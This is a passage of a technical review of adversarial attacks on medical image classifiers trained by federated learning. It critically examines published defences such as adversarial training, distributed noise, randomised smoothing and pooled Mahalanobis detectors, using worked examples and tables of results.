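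Using information from past rounds did not always help an attack transfer to other clients. Among images that fooled the attacker's own model, the share that also fooled other clients' models rose from 75% to 82% for PGD on glioma, but fell from 91% to 86% for FGSM on lymph nodes. The experiments show that an insider can fool other hospitals' models, but the researchers did not train the same network on pooled images for comparison, so the results don't measure how much of the risk comes from federated training.

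### Vision–language models in a federation

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a newer kind of model from OpenAI. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar feature vectors, so it can classify a scan by comparing the scan's feature vector with those of written descriptions of each class.

Five simulated clients trained for 50 rounds, each with one class dominating its data. The images came from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small medical images: organs on CT (OrganAMNIST, eleven classes), colorectal tissue (PathMNIST, nine) and kidney cells (TissueMNIST, eight). The researchers compared four ways of combining the clients' work:

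- FedAvg is ordinary federated averaging.
- FedProx penalises a client whose weights drift far from the global model.
- FedPer shares most of the network but lets each client keep its own final layer.
- FedBN lets each client keep its own normalisation layers, which rescale features to suit local data.

The researchers attacked each model with FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method and MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The budgets were 0.01 (weak), 0.03 (medium) and 0.05 (strong). By their own measure of visual similarity, the strong attacks were visible on all three datasets and the medium ones on TissueMNIST.

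In the main experiments, the clients trained only the final layer and left CLIP's image encoder unchanged. Anyone can download that encoder, so even an outsider could get nearly all of the model's weights. These experiments therefore show more about CLIP's fragility than about the risks of federated training.

Fime and colleagues also conclude that perturbations at one client "propagate through federated aggregation". Ahmed Imteaj, one of the researchers, warns in *Secure Yet Fragile*, a university news article on the study (Nussbaum, 2026), that a vulnerability at one site could spread through training. The main experiments cannot support this conclusion because the researchers altered only test images, after training had finished. They corrupted training only in a separate backdoor experiment. Imteaj's broader point, that privacy alone does not make such a system secure, does not depend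 on this claim.

### Two defences that repair the feature vector

Fime and colleagues tested two defences that need no retraining. The test-time counterattack assumes that adding a little random noise to an attacked image moves its feature vector unusually little. If it detects this, it changes the pixels to push the feature vector away from its current position. CLIPure moves the feature vector directly, towards values that are more likely for clean images. The counterattack makes classification take about 1.2 times as long, and CLIPure about 1.8 times.

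The counterattack relies on almost the opposite assumption to Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise test, which looks for unstable diagnoses. Each assumption could hold for different attacks, because the noise test was tested on attacks that stopped early, and an attack that continues may push the image to a point where the diagnosis is more stable.

The researchers report that both defences partly restore accuracy, and that the counterattack helps FedAvg and FedProx most. Their figures for FedAvg show something different:

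| FedAvg accuracy, % | No defence | Counterattack | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST, weak FGSM | 66.3 | 20.2 | 66.1 |
| OrganAMNIST, weak PGD | 77.0 | 21.0 | 73.8 |
| OrganAMNIST, strong PGD | 49.1 | 16.2 | 53.2 |
| PathMNIST, weak FGSM | 28.5 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| PathMNIST, weak PGD | 37.8 | 31.3 | 39.0 |
| TissueMNIST, weak FGSM | 5.8 | 32.1 | 5.8 |
| TissueMNIST, weak PGD | 3.7 | 32.1 | 3.7 |

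On OrganAMNIST, the counterattack did far more harm than the weak attacks it was meant to correct. It also cut FedProx's accuracy under weak FGSM from 31.3% to 8.5%. CLIPure made little difference to FedAvg in most of these tests.

The recovery on TissueMNIST is doubtful too. With the counterattack, FedAvg's accuracy was exactly 32.07% under all four attacks at all three strengths. The model was probably giving every image the same label, which was correct for about a third of them. The tables don't include the defended models' accuracy on untouched images, which would help to settle this.

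The attack success rates do not support the claim either. For FedAvg under weak FGSM on OrganAMNIST, they were 21.3% with the counterattack and 21.2% with CLIPure, although accuracy differed by 46 percentage points between the two, so they probably do not measure the defended models' answers.

CLIPure's largest gains were with FedPer, although the researchers describe the defence's benefits as limited for FedPer and one other method. On OrganAMNIST, it raised FedPer's accuracy from 0.8% to 28.2% under the weak PGD attack and from 0% to 38.7% under the strong one. A defence should not work better as the attack gets stronger, so these gains also need checking.

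### A ranking that reverses

On OrganAMNIST, FedAvg looked the most robust of the four methods when the clients trained only the final layer, but the least robust when they trained all of CLIP. The next table gives accuracy under weak and strong PGD.

| Accuracy under PGD, % | Final layer only, weak / strong | Whole model, weak / strong |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.0 / 49.1 | 5.2 / 2.4 |
| FedProx | 5.6 / 0.0 | 89.4 / 74.8 |
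| FedPer | 0.8 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 82.1 |
| FedBN | 2.8 / 0.0 | 96.4 / 89.3 |

The fully trained FedAvg model was almost certainly broken before the attack. Weak PGD had a success rate of only 8.8% and left accuracy at 5.2%, so accuracy before the attack cannot have been much above 14%. With only the final layer trained, FedAvg's accuracy before the attack was 90.1%.

FedBN's 89.3% under strong PGD is suspiciously high. Finlayson and colleagues' undefended classifiers fell to 0% with a budget of 0.02, less than half the 0.05 used here. A weak implementation of the attack seems a more likely explanation than exceptional robustness. All the iterative attacks used ten steps, which add up to 0.006 in the weak setting and 0.03 in the strong one, well short of the budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. This may also be why weak PGD did less damage than weak FGSM to FedAvg when only the final layer was trained. The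 results are not a sound basis for a hospital to choose an aggregation method for security.

### When clients have different data

Methods such as FedPer and FedBN give each hospital a slightly different model, so an insider no longer has an exact copy of the target model. How well an attack transfers should then depend on how much the hospitals' models differ.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analysed this for clients that use FedProx. They measured the gap between the loss of an adversarial image on the attacker's model and its loss on the victim's. If the gap is small, an image that badly misleads one model also badly misleads the other. They bounded the gap as follows:

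1. If the loss changes only gradually as the weights change, the gap is at most ι‖w_A − w_V‖. Here w_A and w_V are the weights of the attacker and the victim, and ι is a constant.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global weights, so this distance is zero at first.
3. Each local training step can move the weights apart, because the clients see different proportions of each class.

After m local steps, the bound is

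gap ≤ ι η D Σ b^l G_{m−1−l}, with D = Σ_c |p_A(c) − p_V(c)|.

The first sum runs from l = 0 to m − 1. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, G_t is the largest gradient on the attacker's model after t steps, and b determines how earlier differences grow or shrink. The shares of class c in the two clients' data are p_A(c) and p_V(c). If 75% of the scans at one hospital are normal and 25% show drusen, while another has equal numbers of each, D is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

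This formula follows the proof, since the theorem as printed adds the sum over the gradients instead of multiplying by it. The paper also omits the absolute values in D. Without them D would always be zero, because each client's shares add up to one.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gap. If two hospitals see almost the same mix of diseases, D is close to zero and the attack must transfer. If the mixes differ, the gap can be large or small, so the theorem does not guarantee any protection. It also assumes that images of the same disease look alike at every client, so it does not cover differences between scanners, which caused serious problems for De Fauw and colleagues' retinal system.

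Xiong and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, so their results are not evidence about medical images. They used 10 or 100 simulated clients and a budget of 8/255. The gap in loss tended to grow with the difference in class proportions, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 means a perfectly consistent increase. Attacks succeeded less often as the models' weights differed more.

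These differences did not protect the undefended models, whose accuracy was below 1% under all four attacks, whether the clients had similar or different data. Each client's model had started the latest round from the same global weights, so an attacker's copy was probably still similar enough for the attacks to work.

Differences between clients give more protection against an attacker who has no copy of the weights. Li and colleagues attacked federated and centrally trained models that were equally accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Attacks made with a substitute model trained centrally on all the data had a transfer rate of 91% against the central model but 72% against the federated one. The rate also tended to fall as the researchers divided the data among more clients, made the clients' data less alike, or averaged more clients in each round. This is the best evidence that federated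 training can make a model harder to attack, but it does not apply to an insider who has the weights. An outsider can also reverse much of the drop in transfer rate by training the substitute in a federated way, which gave a rate of 99% when the substitute was trained on all the clients' data.

Darzi and colleagues advise hospitals to keep federations small and limited to trusted partners. A smaller group has fewer members who might turn dishonest or be careless with security, but each member holds a larger share of the training data, which helps a dishonest one build a substitute model if the weights are hidden. They also suggest using diverse data and letting hospitals process their images differently, though they warn this may reduce accuracy. In Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one network's accuracy on untouched images was 94.5% when the clients had similar data and 87.0%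 when their data differed. The attacks succeeded almost every time in both cases.

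## Adversarial training in one hospital and across several

Attacks computed at one hospital often fool the models at others, even when the hospitals' data differ. A federation therefore needs a model that diagnoses attacked scans correctly. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, in which new attacks are computed against the model throughout training and the model is trained to classify the altered scans correctly.

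### The min-max problem

Dong and colleagues write standard adversarial training, which they credit to Mądry and colleagues, as

min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, and the other symbols are as before. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the hospital looks for weights that keep the harm from the worst permitted change small. Ordinary training solves only the outer problem, with δ fixed at zero.

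One training step runs as follows:

1. The computer takes a small batch of scans with known diagnoses, say 64.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each scan, often for seven to ten steps.
3. It calculates the loss on the altered scans, using the original diagnoses, and the slope of that loss for every weight.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then discards the altered scans, because they exploited weak points of the old weights.

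The linear classifier from the earlier worked example shows what this does to the weights. It gave a diseased retina a score of 1.5, and changing each pixel by 0.004 lowered the score by 2.0. The loss is 0.20 on the untouched scan and 0.97 on the altered one. For a diseased scan with score s, the worst possible loss is

ln(1 + exp(−s + ε Σ |w_i|)).

Training can reduce this loss by raising the score or by shrinking the weights. A pixel therefore keeps a large weight only if the evidence it provides outweighs what the attacker can gain by changing it.

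Suppose a pixel averages 0.502 in diseased retinas and 0.500 in healthy ones. Ordinary training can give it a small positive weight, and thousands of such pixels together may improve the diagnosis. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.004 can lower the diseased average to 0.498 and raise the healthy one to 0.504, so that the pixel points to the wrong diagnosis. Adversarial training pushes the pixel's weight towards zero. This makes the model harder to fool, but it also loses some faint, genuine evidence on unaltered scans. Dong and colleagues cite work by Ilyas and colleagues that explains adversarial images similarly, as a result of networks using patterns that predict well but are easy to reverse.

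### Computation, accuracy and attack size

With seven attack steps, each training step needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as long as standard training. In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo could not adversarially train ResNet50 on about 109,000 OCT scans using an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, even with images only 28 pixels across and the FGSM attack, which needs less computation.

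Training fewer weights reduces the time and memory needed. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) froze a large vision transformer and trained a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.4% of the total. On CIFAR-10, this took 31% less time and 71% less graphics memory than training every weight, with about the same robust accuracy (63.0% compared with 62.2%).

The loss of accuracy on untouched scans varies a lot. In Yenumala and colleagues' tests on OCT scans, adversarial training raised DenseNet121's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.005 from 34.4% to 58.1%, and lowered its accuracy on untouched scans from 77.8% to 75.3%. A smaller network, MobileNetV2, seemed to gain even more on breast ultrasound, where accuracy under the same attack rose from 44.9% to 74.4%. But its accuracy on untouched images was only 71.8%, and about 73% of the training images were normal or benign. A model that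 labelled every image normal or benign would score about as well, and no attack could change its output.

Protection also depends on the attacks used in training. The inner search covers only changes within ε, so the model is never trained on larger ones. A hospital could train with a larger ε, but the training attacks could then make more of the image's features misleading, leaving fewer that the model could use.

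### A benchmark on eyes, skin and chests

Dong and colleagues compared five kinds of adversarial training on 1,200 photographs of the retina and 2,750 images of skin. They used ResNet-18 and perturbations of at most 8/255. TRADES, MART and HAT were developed for everyday photographs, and MPAdvT was designed for diagnostic models. The table gives accuracy on binary diagnoses for unaltered images, then under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255 and 8/255.

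| Accuracy, % (untouched / 1/255 / 8/255) | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3 / 12.8 / 0.0 | 64.9 / 36.9 / 1.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.8 / 57.5 / 42.1 | 61.2 / 57.9 / 34.8 |
| TRADES | 62.1 / 58.3 / 25.4 | 62.3 / 58.0 / 18.9 |
| MART | 55.0 / 54.6 / 49.2 | 61.1 / 58.9 / 32.3 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 / 58.7 / 42.7 | 61.2 / 58.2 / 35.7 |
| HAT | 62.5 / 56.7 / 20.0 | 68.6 / 63.2 / 22.3 |

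Every variant helped greatly against changes of one grey level. Dong and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on untouched images slight. That is fair for skin images, where HAT improved accuracy, but on retinal images the loss was between 9 and 16 percentage points.

More seriously, none of these models would be of much use in a clinic. The best retinal model after adversarial training was right on 62.5% of untouched images, on a two-way question where guessing would be right half the time. A model that hardly responds to the image is difficult to attack, which may explain why MART looks the most robust on retinas despite being only 55% accurate before any attack. The low accuracy is probably due in part to the small training set of 960 retinal photographs. The benchmark is better evidence that adversarial training changes a model's behaviour under attack than that it produces a usable diagnostic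 model.

Larger networks were more robust after standard adversarial training. In sorting retinas into four grades of disease, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 24.2% with MobileNetV2, 28.3% with ResNet-18 and 41.5% with the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10. This is further evidence against Ma and colleagues' suggestion that excess complexity makes medical classifiers fragile. HAT didn't follow the trend, scoring 27.5% on the smallest network, 1.7% on ResNet-18 and 43.9% on the largest. A hospital that compared methods only on ResNet-18 would have ranked HAT last, even though it came first on the other two networks.

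Chest X-rays gave an exception to the usual loss of accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases on a sample of 8,000 X-rays and measured the AUC, here as a percentage:

| AUC, % | Untouched | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0 | 23.3 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 35.5 |

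Training at the smaller budget improved the AUC on untouched X-rays by 2.6 points. Dong and colleagues think small perturbations add variety to the training data, because X-rays of different patients look so alike. Under the strongest attack, even the defended models had an AUC well below 50%, which means they usually rated a healthy X-ray as more likely to show disease than a diseased one.

A hospital also needs to know whether robustness learned on one collection of scans carries over to another. Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a version of CLIP, which matches images with text, on one large set of chest X-rays and tested it on three others. With the best of three training methods, the AUC under PGD was 0.69 on CheXpert, 0.54 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.51 on PadChest, which covers 192 conditions. Their conclusion that robustness generalises effectively to other collections holds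 for CheXpert, but the other two results are barely better than chance.

### Adding changes in contrast

Adversarial training prepares a model for tiny, deliberate changes, but a hospital also meets images that differ because of the machine or its settings. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to prepare a model for both. Their method, RTDA, minimises

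L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(x_aug), f(x + δ) ),

where x_aug is a version of the image with, for example, higher contrast. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the probabilities that the model gives to the untouched, modified and attacked versions, and measures how far each of the three lies from that average. It is zero when the model treats all three versions alike, and λ sets how much this agreement counts.

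The researchers compared RTDA with six other methods, training five models per method and attacking them with 20 steps of PGD. The results differed by type of image:

- On 6,432 chest X-rays, plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than RTDA under the stronger attacks. Neither lost accuracy on untouched images.
- On 9,173 mammograms, RTDA was the most accurate method under all but the strongest attacks, where its accuracy fell below 40%.
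- On 3,119 frames from ultrasound videos of the lungs, RTDA stayed above 70% under every attack but never beat plain adversarial training. Both lost some accuracy on untouched frames.

Unlike the models that had only adversarial training, RTDA was also robust to changes in contrast. But the test used the same kind of contrast changes as the training, so the experiment does not show how well RTDA would work on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

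The ordinary mammogram model's accuracy stayed above 50% until ε reached 5, more than 30 times the value used for adversarial training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but the linear example predicts the opposite when ε limits the change to each pixel. The paper does not state how it measures ε. If ε limits the total distance between the original and altered images, a budget of 5 spread evenly over a million-pixel mammogram changes each pixel by only about one grey level, and the model was not unusually robust.

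### Using unlabelled retinal scans

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and expert labels are expensive. The OCT system by Li and colleagues gets around this by training on unlabelled scans as well:

1. The model classifies an untouched, unlabelled scan, and the computer records its answer as a pseudo-label.
2. FGSM alters the scan to push the model away from that answer.
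3. Training teaches the model to give the pseudo-label to the altered scan too.

Adversarial training can use unlabelled scans because it trains the model to keep its output the same when a scan changes slightly, which does not require knowing the true diagnosis. However, a wrong pseudo-label can train the model to give the same wrong output despite such changes. The total loss is the loss on labelled scans plus λ times the loss on unlabelled ones, with λ = 5.

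Li and colleagues used 4,000 labelled scans, 1,000 unlabelled ones and 1,000 for testing, with equal numbers showing neovascularisation, macular oedema, drusen and normal retinas. The training attacks changed each pixel by 0.001 to 0.003. In the next table, the accuracy on untouched scans is calculated from the error counts in the paper.

| Accuracy, % | Untouched | PGD, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
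| Ordinary training | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial training, labelled scans only | 93.3 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial training, with unlabelled scans | 91.3 | 86.4 |

Training with the unlabelled scans more than doubled robust accuracy and barely lowered accuracy on untouched scans. That is a large gain from 25% more images, and the extra scans may not be the only cause. The second method also put much more weight on attacked images, because λ was 5. The researchers did not try the same weighting on the labelled scans alone, which would have separated the two effects.

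The model withstood an attack at ε = 0.005, somewhat larger than those used in training. But when Li and colleagues doubled ε to 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 17.5%.

The second part of the system, a Gaussian-mixture detector fitted to clean scans, is meant to catch attacks that still fool the classifier. At the smaller budget, the classifier already handled most attacked scans correctly, and the detector only reduced total errors on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked scans from 223 to 215. At the larger budget, it cut errors from 912 to 450, counting clean scans that it wrongly rejected. The two defences therefore complement each other, although the attacks did not try to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it would probably do better. Joel and colleagues found that, on cancer images, adversarial training beat detection for MRI but not for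 mammograms, which is another reason to consider using both.

### When each hospital trains on its own scans

Yenumala and colleagues expect defences built for ordinary networks to work in federated learning too, but they ran no federated experiment. In the federated version, the hospitals jointly try to solve

min_θ Σ (n_k/n) E_k[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where E_k is the average over the scans at hospital k and n_k/n is its share of all the scans. A round runs as in ordinary federated averaging, except that each hospital attacks its own scans before training on them. No scan leaves its hospital, altered or not, but every hospital has to pay for the extra computation.

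Suppose hospitals A and B have the same number of scans. Hospital A's scans show only normal retinas and neovascularisation, while hospital B's show only normal retinas and drusen, which push up small bumps in the retina. Suppose also that the weight linking a feature for these bumps to the drusen score starts at 0.50.

At hospital B, the bumps remain a good sign of drusen even under attack, so training raises the weight to 0.90. Hospital A has no drusen cases, and attacks there use the same feature to make normal retinas look like drusen, so training lowers the weight to 0.10. The server averages the two and gets 0.50, the same weight as before the round.

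Ordinary federated training also has this problem, but adversarial training makes it worse because each attack depends on the model's current weights. After many local steps, hospital A is attacking a model that has drifted from hospital B's, so the weak points it finds and repairs may not be those of the averaged model.

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with standard federated adversarial training. When clients had similar data, a VGG11 network correctly classified 93.5% of unaltered images and 81.6% of images altered by an iterative transfer attack at 8/255. When clients had different mixes of classes, the figures were 86.1% and 47.5%, a drop of 7 percentage points on unaltered images and 34 on altered ones. Clients with different mixes also made three passes through their images between averages instead of one, so the extra drift may account for some of the loss.

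### Distributed noise on cancer images

Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023), in *Fed-Safe*, tested a remedy on medical images: brain MRI and microscope images of lymph nodes, divided unevenly among three clients. The server, rather than the hospitals, does the adversarial training:

1. The hospitals train a shared model in the usual way, with noise added for privacy.
2. The server attacks this model and retrains it on a mixture of clean and attacked images.
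3. It adds different random noise to the copy of the weights that it sends to each hospital.

Running the attacks and the retraining in one location avoids conflicting corrections. It also means a dishonest hospital does not have an exact copy of anyone else's model. However, the server needs its own images to attack, which a federation of hospitals may not be able to supply.

The table compares distributed noise with adversarial training alone. Each cell gives the share of diagnoses that the attack changed on the attacker's own copy of the model, then the average share for other clients.

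| Attack success, % (own copy / others) | Adversarial training | Distributed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, attack step 0.017 | 25 / 11 | 23 / 4 |
| Brain MRI, attack step 0.05 | 46 / 27 | 41 / 15 |
| Lymph node, attack step 0.017 | 46 / 17 | 49 / 12 |
| Lymph node, attack step 0.05 | 54 / 32 | 65 / 34 |

The noise gave other hospitals useful extra protection on MRI. On lymph node images, it helped them a little against the smaller attack but did worse than adversarial training on both measures against the larger one. Darzi and colleagues report reductions of up to 8% on the attacker's copy and 27% on average. The largest reductions in their table are 5 and 12 percentage points.

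On a separate set of glioma scans, both defences held attack success to between 0% and 3%. The defences may work well, or the model may be giving nearly every scan the same label, since the study measures attack success only by whether the model's answer changed. Accuracy on untouched images would show which explanation is right, but the study's tables do not include it. Distributed noise needed only 20% of the retraining images to hold attack success on other clients to 12.2% for lymph nodes, 9.7% for meningioma and 0% for glioma, which is encouraging for hospitals with few images to spare.

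Darzi and colleagues also warn that adversarial training can weaken privacy. They cite experiments by Mejia and colleagues in which adversarial training made attacks that reconstruct training data about ten times as effective. This is a serious drawback for hospitals that chose federated learning to protect patients, and it is why Fed-Safe adds noise to the weights.

### Sharing some images or keeping some layers local

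Researchers tested the next three remedies on photographs, not medical images. The simplest is to give every client a few examples of every class. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per class as a shared pool and divided the rest among five clients, giving each client only two classes. Every client then added a random part of the pool to its own images before adversarial training.

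| Share of the pool given to each client | Accuracy, untouched, % | Accuracy under FGSM, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 62.4 | 50.9 |
| 40% | 70.1 | 54.8 |
| 100% | 73.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10%, or 100 images per class. In the two-hospital example, hospital A would now have some scans with drusen, so its training would no longer treat the bumps as only a weakness.

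The figures need some caution because FGSM is a weak test and the researchers also added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt an attack that did not allow for it. A working attack should lower accuracy, but in another of their experiments, with ten clients and similar data, accuracy was higher under PGD (77%) than on untouched images (66%). The large jump from 0% to 10% is probably real, but the small differences after that may not be.

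Sharing images gives up some of the patient privacy that federated learning was meant to protect. For a rare disease, even 100 scans could be most of a hospital's cases. Patients could agree to share their scans, or the hospitals could use a public collection, but public scans may come from different machines. CalFAT shares no images and adjusts each client's scores for the classes most common in its data. In Dang and colleagues' comparison, CalFAT reached 35.0% under FGSM, while sharing images reached 50.2% in the paper's text and 54.7% in its table.

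Xiong and colleagues kept all images local and filtered them before classification. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength:

x = U Σ Vᵀ → U (Σ ⊙ M) Vᵀ

The strengths are the numbers on the diagonal of Σ. A learned mask M multiplies each strength, so it can turn down the patterns that attacks exploit. The clients train the mask and the weights together, with equal emphasis on clean and attacked images. The next table gives results for clients with different data, under the same transfer attack as before.

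| Accuracy, % (untouched / attacked) | Adversarial training | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.1 / 47.5 | 83.6 / 52.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 74.5 / 47.5 | 77.5 / 56.7 |
| House numbers, VGG11 | 93.6 / 27.6 | 94.1 / 29.0 |
| House numbers, Wide-ResNet | 90.8 / 23.5 | 92.0 / 25.2 |

The mask improved results by 5 to 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than 2 on images of house numbers. These attacks were made using another client's model, so the figures do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker with an exact copy of the target model. This matters in a federation because Kim and colleagues found that insiders did far more damage than outsiders to adversarially trained models. Filtering could also be riskier for scans than for photographs, because detecting a faint lesion may depend on patterns that the mask weakens.

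Qi and colleagues had the clients adversarially train a shared set of feature-extracting layers, while each client kept its own final classifier. In their preliminary tests on three sets of photographs, this was more accurate than averaging the whole model, on both untouched and attacked images. In the two-hospital example, A and B could then weigh the bumps differently, though they would still have to measure them in the same way. However, hospital A's classifier would still be poor at recognising drusen when a patient with drusen arrived.

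### Guarantees within a radius

All these robust accuracies depend on the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to a given scan within a stated radius can alter the model's answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the proof does not cover changes beyond the radius.

One such method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a scan, classifies each copy and takes the majority diagnosis. If a random noisy copy gets that diagnosis with probability p, which must be above one half, the majority cannot change as long as the total distance between the original and altered scans is less than

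r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The computer estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 scan by t gives a total distance of 224t, so the guarantee covers an even change of only 0.0014 per pixel, or about a third of a grey level. Covering one full grey level with the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.69 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would hide most lesions.

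Guaranteed accuracy is also much lower than the robust accuracy measured with real attacks. In the CIFAR-10 figures that Tramèr used, it was only about half the best measured accuracy.

In their survey, Dong and colleagues describe a related method for medical imaging, MedRDF, which adds noise to copies of a scan, cleans each copy with a specially trained denoiser and takes a majority vote. A hospital could add MedRDF to an existing model without retraining that model, and doctors would get a confidence score for each diagnosis. Dong and colleagues do not mention a guaranteed radius for the method, and their benchmark includes no certified defence. The "certified" guarantees claimed in Fed-Safe concern the privacy of the training data, not the diagnosis.

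## Building a shared detector while images stay in each hospital

Adversarial training doesn't stop every attack, so a federation may also need a detector. Li, Pan and Zhu fitted theirs to clean retinal scans held in one place. Hospitals that don't pool their scans need another method, and there are at least four, which differ in what each hospital sends out.

| Design | What leaves the hospital | Federated tests on attacked scans |
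|---|---|---|
| Local detectors on a shared feature extractor | Nothing | None known |
| Gaussian detector from pooled statistics | Counts, sums and sums of products, usually once | None known |
| Detector network trained by federated averaging | Network weights, every round | None known |
| Test-time check with a local threshold | Nothing | Partial |

The table covers only the detector, but all four designs also need a common classifier or feature extractor. If the hospitals train that model together instead of downloading it, its weights leave the hospitals in every training round, whichever detector they choose.

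### A separate detector at each hospital

Each hospital can run its own clean scans through the shared extractor, fit a Mahalanobis detector to the feature vectors and set its own threshold, so the detector suits the local scanner. A dishonest member of the federation has no copy of another hospital's detector, but knows the extractor and could guess at the fitted parameters and threshold.

The main problem is a shortage of scans. ResNet-18, a small common network, produces feature vectors of 512 numbers, and their covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. With only 300 scans, the matrix has no inverse, which the Mahalanobis score requires. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which *Distribution Alignment for One-Shot Federated Learning via Optimal Transport* (2026) applies to small sites for this reason. A common version replaces the measured covariance S with

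(1 − α) S + α (tr(S)/d) I,

where d is the number of features, tr(S)/d is their average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This blends the measured covariance with one in which every feature varies equally and independently. The inverse now exists, but the detector has only a guess about directions in which the 300 scans did not vary. A hospital that has never scanned a patient with drusen also has no drusen average, so it may flag the first such patient who arrives.

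### Pooling statistics instead of scans

The Mahalanobis detector needs only the average feature vector for each diagnosis and one shared covariance matrix. Hospitals can compute both together without sending a feature vector for any individual scan. Write φ for the feature vector of a scan. Each hospital calculates:

- the number of its scans with each diagnosis c;
- the sum of φ over those scans;
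- the sum of φφᵀ over all its scans, where φφᵀ is the outer product, a table of every feature multiplied by every other.

The server adds up the hospitals' contributions to get the totals N_c, A_c and B. The average for diagnosis c is μ_c = A_c / N_c. The covariance is the average of (φ − μ_c)(φ − μ_c)ᵀ over all N scans. Multiplying out the brackets gives

φφᵀ − φμ_cᵀ − μ_cφᵀ + μ_cμ_cᵀ.

Summed over the scans with diagnosis c, each of the two middle terms comes to −N_c μ_cμ_cᵀ and the last to +N_c μ_cμ_cᵀ. One negative term is left over, so

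S = (1/N) ( B − Σ_c N_c μ_cμ_cᵀ ).

Every term on the right is a total that doesn't depend on which hospital held which scan, so the result is exactly what a pooled archive would give, apart from rounding. In *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning*, Guan, Zhou and Gu (2025) measured differences of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ from the pooled values. For ten classes and 512 features, each client sent 267,274 numbers once, whereas sending the whole network takes 11.2 million numbers every round.

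Guan and colleagues measure the covariance around the overall average. This counts the differences between diagnoses as ordinary variation, so a detector using it would flag too few inputs. The formula above uses the average for each diagnosis, as does *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (Turazza, Picone and Mamei, 2026). That paper divides by N minus the number of classes rather than N, which makes little difference with thousands of scans.

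Both studies used the statistics to classify everyday photographs, not to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, one of Turazza and colleagues' classifiers scored 86.1% however unevenly they divided the images. Federated averaging with 50 rounds scored 91.5% on a moderately uneven split but 77.4% on a very uneven one. The classifier that scored 86.1% reached only 62.2% on photographs of house numbers, well below federated averaging. Exact statistics are therefore of limited use if the features don't suit the images.

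Nobody seems to have tested a pooled Gaussian detector on attacked scans in a federation. Tests of centrally fitted detectors are still relevant, because pooling produces the same detector when the extractor and scans are the same. The pooled Mahalanobis detector is therefore as weak against informed attackers as the centrally fitted one.

The method requires every hospital to use exactly the same extractor, which rules out FedBN because its normalisation layers differ between hospitals. Pooled sums are also not enough for kernel density or local intrinsic dimensionality, which compare a new scan with individual training scans. Kernel density was among the best detectors in Ma and colleagues' tests on medical images, so hospitals that pool only sums cannot use a strong candidate.

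### When two hospitals have different scanners

Suppose the feature vector is a single number and all the scans are normal. Hospital A has two scans, with feature values 1 and 3, and hospital B has two, with values 5 and 7. The difference between the hospitals might come entirely from their scanners.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 12 | 16 |
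| Sum of squares | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| Mean | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The pooled variance is 84/4 − 4² = 5, the same as for the four numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 in one archive.

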